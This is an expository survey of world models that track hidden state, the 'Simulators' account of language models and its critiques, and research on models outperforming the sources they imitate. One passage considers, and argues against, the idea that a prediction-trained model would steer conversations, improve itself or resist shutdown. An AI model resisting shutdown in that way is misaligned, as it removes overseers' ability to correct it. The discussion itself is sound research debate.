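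Information about actions can also help a model distinguish impossible events from unusual-looking ones. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trained a model called Fork-JEPA to compare the futures that follow from different actions. The researchers then moved an object to a place no action could have taken it, or changed a colour in the scene. On one task, Fork-JEPA's error was 7.5 times as high for the impossible movement as for the new colour, compared with 1.3 times for an existing model. This partly addresses the worry that such models respond only to unusual pixels, though the gap between the two models was smaller on the other tasks.

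To predict what happens when an agent reopens a drawer, a model needs some record of what was inside. Zhu distinguishes latent-space models, which compress the history into an internal state and predict how that state changes, from models that predict observations directly. The latter often keep earlier observations available and work out the present situation from them each time.

Stored observations can become out of date. *WorldCraft* (2026) describes an interactive video model in which a user can move both the camera and the objects. Suppose the user turns the camera away from a chair and then moves the chair across the room. The model's memory still contains frames with the chair in its old place. WorldCraft therefore keeps a separate record of the object's path and updates it while the object is out of view. When the camera returns, WorldCraft uses this record to place the object and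 ignores stored frames of the same view from just before the object went out of view. The remaining frames still help it reproduce the object's appearance and the rest of the room. This solution depends on a specified path, so it doesn't predict where an object would have gone by itself.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same general formula to text. It presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of computer environment for AI agents, including command-line terminals, search engines, web browsers and phones. An action might be a command or a tap on a button. The observation is the text the computer returns or, for a phone or browser, a written description of what is on the screen.

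The team collected more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments. In the first stage of training, the model learned to predict the environments' responses token by token. This was the only stage that consisted purely of predicting recorded data. The model then trained on examples that included explicit reasoning about the next state. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another language model rated highly, with automatic checks for some cases.

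A real terminal keeps track of its files and running programs whether or not they appear on the screen. The Qwen model must work out the current state from only the text of the instructions and earlier turns. In one example, the instructions describe a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. If the agent tries to install a large program, the download has to succeed and the unpacking has to fail. If the agent later checks the disk, the response should show that the temporary folder is full, and a list of downloads should include the leftover file, even though neither fact has appeared on the screen before.

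Some recordings of phones and browsers showed the same screen before and after an action, usually because the system was slow to respond. The team removed them because the model would have learned to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. The team also gave little weight to responses that only repeated the agent's input.

In tests that compared predicted responses with those of real environments, the model outperformed the leading general-purpose models of the time. Factual accuracy remained the weakest of the five qualities the team scored during reinforcement learning, possibly because the history often determines which files should exist but not the contents of a file or web page the agent has never opened.

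A model can also store the hidden state explicitly. In Six, Panse and colleagues' *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes a program that specifies how an environment changes and what an agent would see. The program approximates the belief update described earlier by tracking many possible hidden states and giving more weight to those that fit each new observation. The language model revises the program to improve its predictions. It is given a list of the features a state can have, such as an agent's position or the object it is carrying, but never the true hidden states. In small grid worlds and puzzles, the method performed about as well as one that had access to the hidden states.

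### Whether to generate the full observation

People and programs can use complete generated observations directly. An agent can practise in a simulated terminal because the simulator returns the same kind of text as a real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained partly in simulation, with difficulties added on purpose, improved more than those trained only in real environments. An exact file name or error message can also matter many steps later, so a model that discarded it as unpredictable detail would be of little use. Predictions are also easier to check when they have the same form as the data.

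A model can generate several distinct possibilities for what it has not observed, instead of one blurred average. Karlsson and colleagues built a model that generates possible road layouts from a car's cameras and laser scanner. They had no complete maps to train it on, but a moving car later sees places that were hidden earlier, so they used the later observations as the answers to predictions from the earlier ones. Where the layout was predictable, a single generated map had an overlap score of 96% with the true one. Where it was uncertain, the best of 32 maps closed 62% of the gap to a perfect prediction. Choosing the best map requires knowing the true layout, so the 62% figure measures how close the model's possibilities came to the truth, not whether the model could identify the right one.

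The argument against predicting full observations is that most of their content may be irrelevant to the task. A robot that has to avoid a car doesn't need to predict the leaves reflected in the car's windows, and doing so uses capacity and computing time. A realistic picture may also hide a mistake in the model's representation of the state. *World Observer* (2026) warns that models which generate unseen events can drift towards states that are plausible but wrong. Its system generates a panoramic video alongside the ordinary view to keep depicting things outside the camera's frame.

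Neither approach has a clear advantage on hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar cite IntPhys scores of 87.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4% for Cosmos, a model that generates video as a sequence of tokens. These results count against the idea that success on such tests requires predicting abstract representations. The systems differ in several ways besides what they predict, and the experiments with V-JEPA 2 suggest that the choice of what to hide during training also matters.

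### When something stays out of view

Xie and Alanwar adapted their test to models that generate pixels or tokens. VideoMAE reconstructed a large hidden ball for about 0.3 seconds and smaller ones hardly at all. Cosmos, which always predicts later frames from earlier ones, still predicted a ball in a stationary box after more than two seconds. If the box moved, Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene but did not link it to the box. V-JEPA 2 also failed with the moving box, and it had lost track of most of the balls in stationary boxes. Longer gaps are harder. In one scene examined in *IntPhys 2* (2025), the original V-JEPA's prediction error was no higher when a ball failed to reappear after almost 200 frames, although its input still included frames showing the ball.

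Larger video generators can often bring a hidden object back with roughly the right appearance, but they tend to leave out the changes that should have happened while it was hidden. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) had models generate videos of everyday processes, such as a match burning or water filling a glass. When the whole process was in view, it progressed correctly in 85% of videos from Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. When a curtain, darkness or something similar interrupted the view, the figure fell to 17%. Genie 3, a Google model in which the user controls the camera, continued the process in only 3% of videos when the camera turned away and back. Models with added memory tended even more strongly to keep the scene still.

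*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but a model may show it still on the floor. The models had more trouble with objects that should have changed in place than with objects that should have moved. Increasing one model from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters did not help. Both studies relied on AI models to judge the videos. *World Observer* argues that such judges can rate whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where an object should be.

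A model can probably learn easily to predict that a hidden object stays where it was last seen, because many things in ordinary video are still in the same place when they come back into view. The further training in the table above had this effect. After 0.8 seconds, V-JEPA 2's prediction for the moving ball was usually closest to a scene in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible.

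A language-based simulator can keep a fact available for much longer, as long as the text recording it fits in the model's input. The Qwen Team limited the input to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and notes that staying faithful to the history becomes harder as the history grows. Once the text recording a fact is gone, the model can only guess. A program with an explicit state, like those of Six and colleagues, can keep a record of a hidden object indefinitely, but only if its list of possible features includes that kind of object.

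## The account of language models as simulators

The Qwen Team trained a model on records of computers in order to simulate them. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, argued that any model trained purely to predict its data is already a simulator, whether the data are text, pixels or the states of a game. The essay came out a few months before ChatGPT and drew on janus's long experience of generating text with OpenAI's GPT-3. In it, janus asked what such a model would become if its predictions kept improving, and thought that the usual terms for advanced AI, such as "agent", "oracle" and "tool", which predated capable language models, gave misleading answers.

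### From prediction to simulation

The argument starts from log loss. Suppose that in a given context, the process behind the data produces the next token x with probability p(x), and a model predicts it with probability q(x). The model's average loss in that context is

H(p) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. H(p) is the entropy of the process, which is the loss that remains even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities. The sum is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every token. Matching the process in this way is what janus calls the "simulation objective".

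A rule for predicting the next token can also produce text. The essay's example is the sentence "The answer is a question", which gives a model four predictions to make during training. It has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on, with the correct token added to the text after each prediction. After training, a program can generate new text by adding the model's own predictions instead. This doesn't work with a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because its output is a label and its input has to be a photograph.

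Around 1950, Claude Shannon generated text by repeatedly sampling from tables of letter frequencies. Language models in 2022 used the same process with more accurate probabilities. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, the sequences it generates are as likely as they would be in the real data. As a model approaches that point, janus argued, its output should become harder to distinguish from real text.

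This depends on how the model learns. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One GAN described in the essay always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw convincingly and training rewarded images without them. A language model can't lower its loss by avoiding difficult subjects, because the recorded text determines what it has to predict.

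### Laws and the things that obey them

The essay's main distinction is between a rule and what it generates. The simulator is the learned rule, and a simulacrum is a character, process or thing that appears in what the rule generates. Physics, for example, governs both a student who fails an algebra exam and one who passes, so wrong answers reflect the student's ability, not a flaw in physics. Another of janus's comparisons is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The rule generates patterns called gliders that travel across the grid, though the rule itself doesn't move.

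A single scene can contain several simulacra with conflicting aims, and they may all disappear when the scene changes. A simulated villain may plan carefully and still fail through overconfidence, because that often happens to villains in stories. A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce cleverer characters, since much of the text it has to predict is foolish. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a predictive model can simulate agents with any aims and any level of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power.

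On this account, a wrong answer on a test shows that one simulacrum, set up by one prompt, got the question wrong. The essay cites results in which GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt looked like Python code, and its scores on other tests rose by up to 30% when researchers changed the order of the examples in the prompt. A score from a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the most the model can do.

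The essay acknowledges that the comparison with physics is limited. The student's knowledge of algebra is in the student, not in the laws of physics. But much of what a simulated mathematician can recall comes from the language model's weights, and a ten-word prompt can elicit it. A simulated character's knowledge is therefore partly in the model, which corresponds to the laws of physics, and partly in the prompt.

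### What a dataset can teach

The laws of physics apply even to situations that have never occurred. Language is similarly open-ended because words can combine in endless new ways, and most prompts that lead to coherent text never appeared in the training data. A model that has learned how the parts of a description combine can continue a story about a person and a room that nobody has described before.

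From this, janus claimed that the upper limit on what a dataset's examples can teach is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the best example. That structure is everything the examples together imply about what follows from what, and under which conditions. The essay adds that extracting this knowledge may not be easy.

Suppose a dataset contains a million chess games between beginners. None is an example of excellent play, but together they show how every piece moves and what counts as a win. Those rules determine the best move in every position, so the data imply more than any of the players knew. However, training on these games rewards a model for predicting beginners' moves, so an accurate model asked to continue one of the games will play like a beginner.

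The claim is therefore about what information the data contain. A model may not have extracted that information, or may not use it when prompted. Proofs that a model can outperform its sources need further assumptions. As janus recognised, the limit is also lower when the records omit conditions that affected the outcome or cover only some of the possible situations.

The essay's evidence for the claim turned out to be weak. It cited the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict actions from past events and the score that followed, so that a user can ask it for actions that lead to a high score. According to the essay, this method had matched the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had tested it replied that the original paper used random behaviour only in a toy example. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, random training data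 had given only 4% of the performance of expert data. In a reply included in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the author thanked the researcher and promised to correct the essay.

### Why the older labels did not fit

An agent acts to achieve a goal. Reinforcement learning often produces a system with one fairly stable goal, so people can treat the trained network and the agent as the same thing. This doesn't work for a base model, because the same network can write the orders of two opposing generals, whose goals conflict.

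The essay finds nothing in the training that would lead such a network to steer conversations towards predictable text, improve itself or resist being shut down. An agent whose goal was accurate prediction would have reasons to do these things, and some people have suggested that the network is still an agent of this kind. But during training the model doesn't generate any text that affects later questions, so it is never rewarded for the consequences of its output.

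Barnes points out in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* that training adjusts the activations at early positions partly to help with predictions at later ones. A footnote in janus's essay makes the same qualification, and janus later added that preparing for later tokens might make the model less accurate on the present one. But the model can't gain by steering the text towards something easier to predict, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

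In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system built to give true answers. A base model instead predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. If the likely author would get the answer wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer. In the essay's terms, training favours realism over correctness, since a model that could produce only true statements would be bad at predicting fiction.

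The essay also objects to "tool", because a tool has a particular job, whereas a base model can do many jobs without being trained specifically for any of them.

"Behaviour cloning" comes closer. It is a form of predictive learning in which a model learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. But the term traditionally implied a single demonstrator whose ability limited the model's. Internet text has an enormous number of authors, and a prompt can describe a situation that none of them was ever in.

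These arguments concern base models. Post-training can make one character, such as a helpful assistant, much more likely than any other, and some of the older labels may then fit better.

### The text or the world behind it

"Simulation" can mean two different things here. On the textual reading, the state of the simulation is the text so far, the model supplies the rule for updating it, and each new token is one step. On the world reading, the network contains a working model of the people and places behind the text, simulates what happens to them next, and takes the next words from the result.

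The textual reading is true of any predictor that runs in a loop, so it conveys little. A hidden Markov model is informative because its present state makes the rest of the past irrelevant. When the state is the entire text, no part of the past becomes irrelevant. Greenblatt (2023), in the discussion of *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, pointed out that any random process fits this description if its state includes its whole history.

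The world reading would be a major claim about how networks work, and critics attacked the essay for making it. Habryka, who reviewed the essay, thought it unlikely that a language model answers a geography or arithmetic question by simulating the mind of whoever wrote it. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis thought that language models are predictors that probably don't work by running a simulation step by step, and that "simulators" may have been the wrong word. But Davis still thought the essay described the most surprising recent development in AI.

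Later comments by janus mostly support the textual reading. In one, janus describes a simulacrum as an automaton in which the prompt is the changing state, the language model is the rule, and a random number generator picks the tokens. In another, janus says that the essay is mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and that those who find it controversial have mostly misunderstood it. But the essay's wording may have contributed to the misunderstanding. A commenter on Greenblatt's post counted 47 uses of "physics" and thought that only the first few made clear it was a metaphor.

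In another comment, janus goes beyond the textual reading without adopting the world reading. Asked about physics at the smallest scale, janus replied that knowing it would rarely help a language model, because a text doesn't specify the positions of atoms. According to janus, the model has to work at a higher level of description and treat its input as "probabilistic evidence for unobserved variables" that affect what comes next.

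This is the most useful version of the account, because it can be true or false of a particular network. On this version, the network keeps something like a belief state, with the text as its observations. Shai and colleagues found such states in small transformers trained on data from artificial processes. The evidence from models trained on ordinary language is weaker. Even a network with a belief state need not work anything like the author's mind, just as a detective may form an accurate picture of a burglar from footprints without thinking as the burglar did.

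Some of a model's mistakes show what the unobserved variables must include. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (2023) describes a language model that reviewed nonexistent films in the voices of characters known for their honesty. An honest character should have said that the films did not exist. Barnes gives a similar example, in which a model was given only the title of a blog post and asked what the post said about the history of its field. The model answered as if it had the full post.

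Barnes suggests that the model learned this partly from documents with missing pieces, such as text that was inside a picture or was lost during data processing. After such a gap, a real document carries on as though the missing text were there. This explanation fits the simulator account, because "part of this document is missing" is also a hypothesis about unobserved causes. But anyone who uses the account to predict a model's behaviour must also consider how documents reach a training set, not only the characters in them.

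Even a perfect predictor of text would not always be a perfect simulator of nature. Suppose a prompt describes an expensive experiment that no one has run and ends with the heading "Results". In Barnes's view, the correct continuation is not well defined, and the model might give the results a person would have made up rather than what the experiment would have found.

### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

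*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. This is a reply to the common argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line is "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote the line could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model predicting the line sees 8633 first and has to factor it. A computer can multiply primes with hundreds of digits almost instantly, but factoring the product is vastly harder.

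Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. To fully predict the results section of a scientific paper, one would have to know in advance what happened in the laboratory. An author may spend days on an essay, while a model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. Predicting which slip of the tongue someone will make would require knowing them very well, even though making the slip takes no skill. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who works out what mistakes her character would make and then performs them, though she may be much less prone to error than the character.

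Yudkowsky and janus agree that the ability of the writers doesn't limit what prediction can reward. But Yudkowsky concludes that language models are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", and that it would be surprising if they solved their task by thinking as humans do. In the prime number example, the writer started with the factors, but the predictor starts with the product. Repeating the writer's steps would not help, so a good predictor has to factor the product, which the writer never did.

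This is a strong objection to the world reading, at least in its simplest form. It is much weaker against the textual reading, which doesn't require a simulator to copy the writer's method. janus has written that predictors "are (with a sampling loop) simulators". A model could factor the number by any method, and a program could still draw tokens from its predictions.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky's post also questioned the step from the training task to the trained model. One noted that the post's examples establish that the task is prediction, but its title and last line make a claim about what the models are. A loss function scores a model's outputs but doesn't specify how the model should produce them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors at the same level as language models, since brains predict the next piece of sensory data.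 Few people would consider this a complete description of how a person does algebra.

Other reviewers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human, because being human has no fixed standard of success and people also face tasks at which they could always improve. Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower interpretation that training continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human ability. How far a model gets will depend on its architecture, size and data. A model that can't factor 8633, for example, will spread its probability over many pairs of numbers and incur the resulting loss.

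### One author or many

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects for a different reason, which is that "simulation" suggests a single course of events, while a language model's prediction covers every situation that could have led to the text so far. Greenblatt's example is a news story from New York that begins by saying the politician John McCain "was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". An OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. But the text was hardly enough to identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, or when the story appeared.

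In general, if z stands for a possible author and set of circumstances, an ideal prediction is

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, z) P(z | text),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities for z. Suppose there are only two, a satirist with probability 0.9 and an ordinary reporter with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the satirist would quote a bewildered bystander in the next sentence half the time, and the reporter one time in ten. The prediction for such a quotation is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, a figure that fits neither writer. If the program's random draw produces the quotation, it becomes part of the text, and the probability of satire rises to 0.45 / 0.46, or about 98%.

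Generation therefore gradually narrows down the possible authors. An ideal predictor produces each text with the same probability as if one author were drawn at random at the start, according to the initial probabilities, and wrote the whole text. This is because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities predicted for its tokens, and that product equals the average of the probabilities the different authors would give the text, weighted by how likely each author was at the start. A completed text can thus read like the work of one person, although the model did not choose an author in advance.

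The objection was more about wording than facts. A commenter replied that they had always taken a simulator to simulate a distribution over worlds, which collapses as the text provides more information. Greenblatt agreed that the essay meant this, and objected only that people don't normally use "simulation" this way.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the idea with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. The paper recommends describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can talk about what the character believes without attributing the belief to the underlying model.

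*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can infer from the context, at least roughly, what the writer believes and wants, and use this to predict what the writer will say next. It can do so even though its training data usually contain no direct record of these beliefs and aims, only what people wrote. The beliefs and aims are hidden causes of the text, and would be part of z in the formula above.

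There is some direct evidence that large base models can identify authors. janus gave the GPT-4 base model two comments from LessWrong, an internet forum, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to different names. The model gave the true author a probability of about 92% for one comment and 6% for the other. The prompt did not mention the forum, but the model gave substantial probability only to people who commented there.

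Gwern, who had written more than 11,000 comments on the forum, wrote the easier comment. In reply to janus, Pfau described an earlier and less favourable test, in which GPT-3 had to identify who wrote new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers. Pfau's best estimate was that it succeeded about 10% of the time, after a rough correction for tweets that gave away the author's name. These results match Greenblatt's expectation that a model could have a separate estimate for a prolific author with a distinctive style, though not for everyone who might have written a passage.

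### Accurate prediction with poor generation

Greenblatt's other objection is more serious, because it challenges the inference that a model that predicts well also simulates well. The example is a language model with an extra token in its vocabulary that never occurs in real text. The modified model always gives this token a probability of 1% and reduces every other probability in proportion.

On real text, the adjusted model gives each token 0.99 times the probability it had before the adjustment, so its loss rises only slightly, by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) When the model generates text, however, each step has a 1% chance of producing the spurious token, and the chance that a text of n tokens contains it at least once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

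| Length of generated text | Chance that it contains the spurious token |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 9.6% |
| 100 tokens | 63.4% |
| 300 tokens | 95.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.996% |

Almost every long text this model generates would be impossible in the real data. The error barely raises the loss, because the loss is computed only on real text, where the token is absent. It affects the loss only through the 1% of probability missing from the correct answers.

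The spurious token never appears in training, so no training example shows how a text should continue after it. Greenblatt notes that the model could also follow it with anything without further increasing the loss.

A variant of the example needs no extra loss. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a short code that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose every text in the training data begins with 30 tokens of hash code, followed by the 30 random tokens that produced the code. A realistic model can't work out the random tokens from the code, so the best it can do is spread its predictions evenly. When it generates a text, it will produce a code and then 30 tokens that almost certainly don't match it.

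The model could then compute the hash of those tokens and detect the mismatch, which never occurs in real data. From then on it could behave in any way without affecting its training loss. Yudkowsky's list of primes has the same structure. A person writing such a list can choose the factors first, but a model generating it from left to right must start with a product it may be unable to factor.

Greenblatt accepts the essay's claim that a perfect predictor would generate texts with the same probabilities as the real data. But a model has to be very close to perfect to generate long texts with few errors. For the spurious token to appear in no more than about a tenth of 1,000-token texts, its probability would have to fall to around 0.01%, which adds only 0.0001 nats per token to the loss. Small prediction errors matter more in longer texts, and the smaller they are, the less training lowers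 the loss by removing them.

The examples prove that low loss doesn't guarantee realistic generation, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces models this strange. As practical evidence, Greenblatt noted in 2023 that language models often got stuck in repetitive loops that would be extremely unlikely in human writing, but was not confident that the loops had the same cause. Barnes expected long generated texts to drift from the training data as errors accumulated. A more capable model might also recognise that it was continuing text from a language model, and then imitate the output of earlier models in its training data.

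The essay itself reports that processes simulated with GPT-3 kept their continuity for up to hundreds of pages. According to a commenter on Barnes's post, janus's long simulations probably involved a fair amount of human input, with someone choosing which branches to continue and sometimes changing the prompt. Discarding a bad continuation removes an error before the model builds on it, so these texts don't show how long the model would have maintained continuity by itself.

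## When a model outperforms every source it learned from

A program that draws moves at random from an accurate model of beginners' chess, in proportion to their likelihood, plays like a beginner. The same program can play better than any of those beginners if it always takes the model's most likely move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *transcendence*, also the title of their paper, for cases where a model trained to imitate several sources scores higher than the best of them.

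To define this precisely, suppose there are k sources, and source i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). Let r(x, y) be the score for that answer. The average score of any way of answering, f, is

R(f) = E[Σ f(y | x) r(x, y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and E means the average over the test questions. A trained model f̂ achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

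where the right-hand side is the score of the best single source. The result depends on the choice of questions, so a model can transcend its sources on one test and not on another. The model also never sees the scores in training. Reinforcement learning does use them, and can take a model past its sources in a different way, but here the model only imitates.

### Why exact imitation is not enough

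Suppose that every source is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the model learns the average of its sources:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

The score of a mixture of answers is the same mixture of their scores. Therefore

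R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

because an average can't be greater than the largest number in it. Under these assumptions, a perfect imitator never beats its best source, and it equals that source only when all the sources score the same.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each answer three yes-or-no questions, and each gets a different one wrong.

| Question | Anna | Ben | Carla | Model's probability for the right answer | Model's likeliest answer |
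|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | 2/3 | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 2/3 | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 2/3 | right |
| Average score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

A program that samples answers from the model's probabilities scores 2/3 on average, as each person does. Always picking the same model's most likely answer gets all three right.

Programs that generate text usually control this choice with a setting called temperature, written τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely answer. In the example, the chance of a right answer rises from 67% at a temperature of 1 to 80% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform every source at low enough temperatures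 exactly when its most likely answers, taken together, score higher than the best source.

A model can outperform its source even when it learns from only one. For example, a quiz player might know the answer to a question with four options but be so distracted that they pick at random 80% of the time. They would then choose the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A model that learns to imitate the player and then picks the most likely option is always right.

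When a model learns from many sources, choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) extends the theorem to votes of unequal weight.

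### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on records of human games from the website Lichess. They trained transformers to predict the text of each game, including its result, without giving them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

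At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely continuation, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

The researchers analyzed 100 games between the first model and the weakest of the three Stockfish levels to find where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, averaged over its moves. The gain was large in a few positions and slight in most others. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This pattern fits the idea of a vote. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common move.

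After about the first 15 moves, however, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model has no set of recorded replies to count as votes. It has to generalise from positions that it represents as similar.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players may share more of their weaknesses. To check this explanation, they measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. As the explanation predicts, moves were most varied in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least varied in the data from players rated up to 1500.

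This evidence is modest because the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. Moves can also vary because several are equally good, and that kind of variation would not help a vote. A simpler experiment also supports the explanation. Five artificial sources each sorted points into ten classes using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers outperformed the best source when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

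A rating of 1500 is also far below the perfect play that the records imply in principle. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Sources that write about what they know

People don't write about every subject equally often, so the proof's main assumption rarely holds for ordinary text. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, all the sources answer the same questions, and their separate errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, sources differ in what they write about, and the model learns most about each subject from those who know it best. In skill generalisation, the model combines what different sources know to answer questions that none of them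 answered.

Selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about cryptography and law, and the model learns from one cryptographer and one lawyer.

| | Cryptography | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Lawyer | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model, if both write equally about both subjects | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model, if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject | 78% | 78% | 78% |

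The last row comes from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The model still imitates the average of its sources exactly, but that average now gives more weight to the better source on each subject.

For two sources, a and b, let g(a | x) be the share of the training answers to question x that came from a, and let s(a, x) be the average score of a's answers to that question. Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can outperform both sources only if

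E[(s(a, x) − s(b, x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

In other words, each source must tend to supply more of the answers to the questions it answers better. In the example, the difference in score and the difference in share are both 0.6 for cryptography and both −0.6 for law. The two differences multiply to 0.36 in each subject, so the average product is also 0.36.

The condition comes from adding two requirements. To outperform a, the model must gain more from b's answers where b is better than it loses from them where b is worse, so E[g(b | x) (s(b, x) − s(a, x))] must be positive. To outperform b, the same must hold with the sources exchanged. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for transcendence, because the sum can be positive even when one requirement fails. Suppose the cryptographer answers 80% of legal questions correctly and the lawyer 70%, with everything else unchanged.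 The average product is still positive, at 0.15, but the model scores 75%, below the cryptographer's 85%.

To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from the online database Wikidata and invented new names, so that no language model could have already learned the facts. Each simulated source had its own version of this world, in which random errors replaced some of the facts. The sources produced short paragraphs about the entities, and a language model trained on these paragraphs then had to complete statements of the true facts.

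In the denoising test, each source knew 20% of the facts. With 100 sources, the model completed more than 80% of the statements correctly when it chose its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%, as expected from the proof. About 20 of the 100 sources agree on the right answer, while the other 80 spread their errors over many different answers. The right answer is therefore usually the most common one, even without a majority.

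In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the sources different areas of expertise. If a source was right about a proportion s of the facts in an area, it included each fact from that area with probability

αs + (1 − α).

When α is 1, a source includes 90% of the facts in an area where it is right 90% of the time, and 10% in an area where it is right 10% of the time. When α is 0.8, these figures become 92% and 28%, so the source writes more about subjects it knows little about. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough sources and a high α, the model answered almost perfectly, even when each source knew only 1% of the facts. But the errors were again random, so some of the gain may have come from denoising.

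### Facts that no source knew

Suppose one source records who wrote a film, and another records which award that writer received. Neither source alone is enough to work out which award the film's writer won, but a model that has learned both facts could work it out. For their generalisation test, Abreu and colleagues made each source accurate in a single area. They trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on paragraphs of single facts, along with up to 80,000 two-step facts that each stayed within one source's area. They then tested the model on two-step facts that crossed from one area to another.

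| Method | Accuracy on two-step facts that no source knew |
|---|---|
| Giving the most common answer for the second step | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate entity before answering | over 60% |

No source could have worked out these answers, so even a score of 20% would technically count as transcendence. It is more useful to compare the model with the shortcut in the first row. That comparison suggests the model did combine facts from different sources, but not reliably. The model was almost perfect on the single facts, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its errors.

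Naming the intermediate entity helps for the same reason that going through a middle variable helped in the experiments by Prystawski and colleagues. Each step then requires a fact that some source stated, so the model only has to select it. A model that answers directly has to carry out both steps internally.

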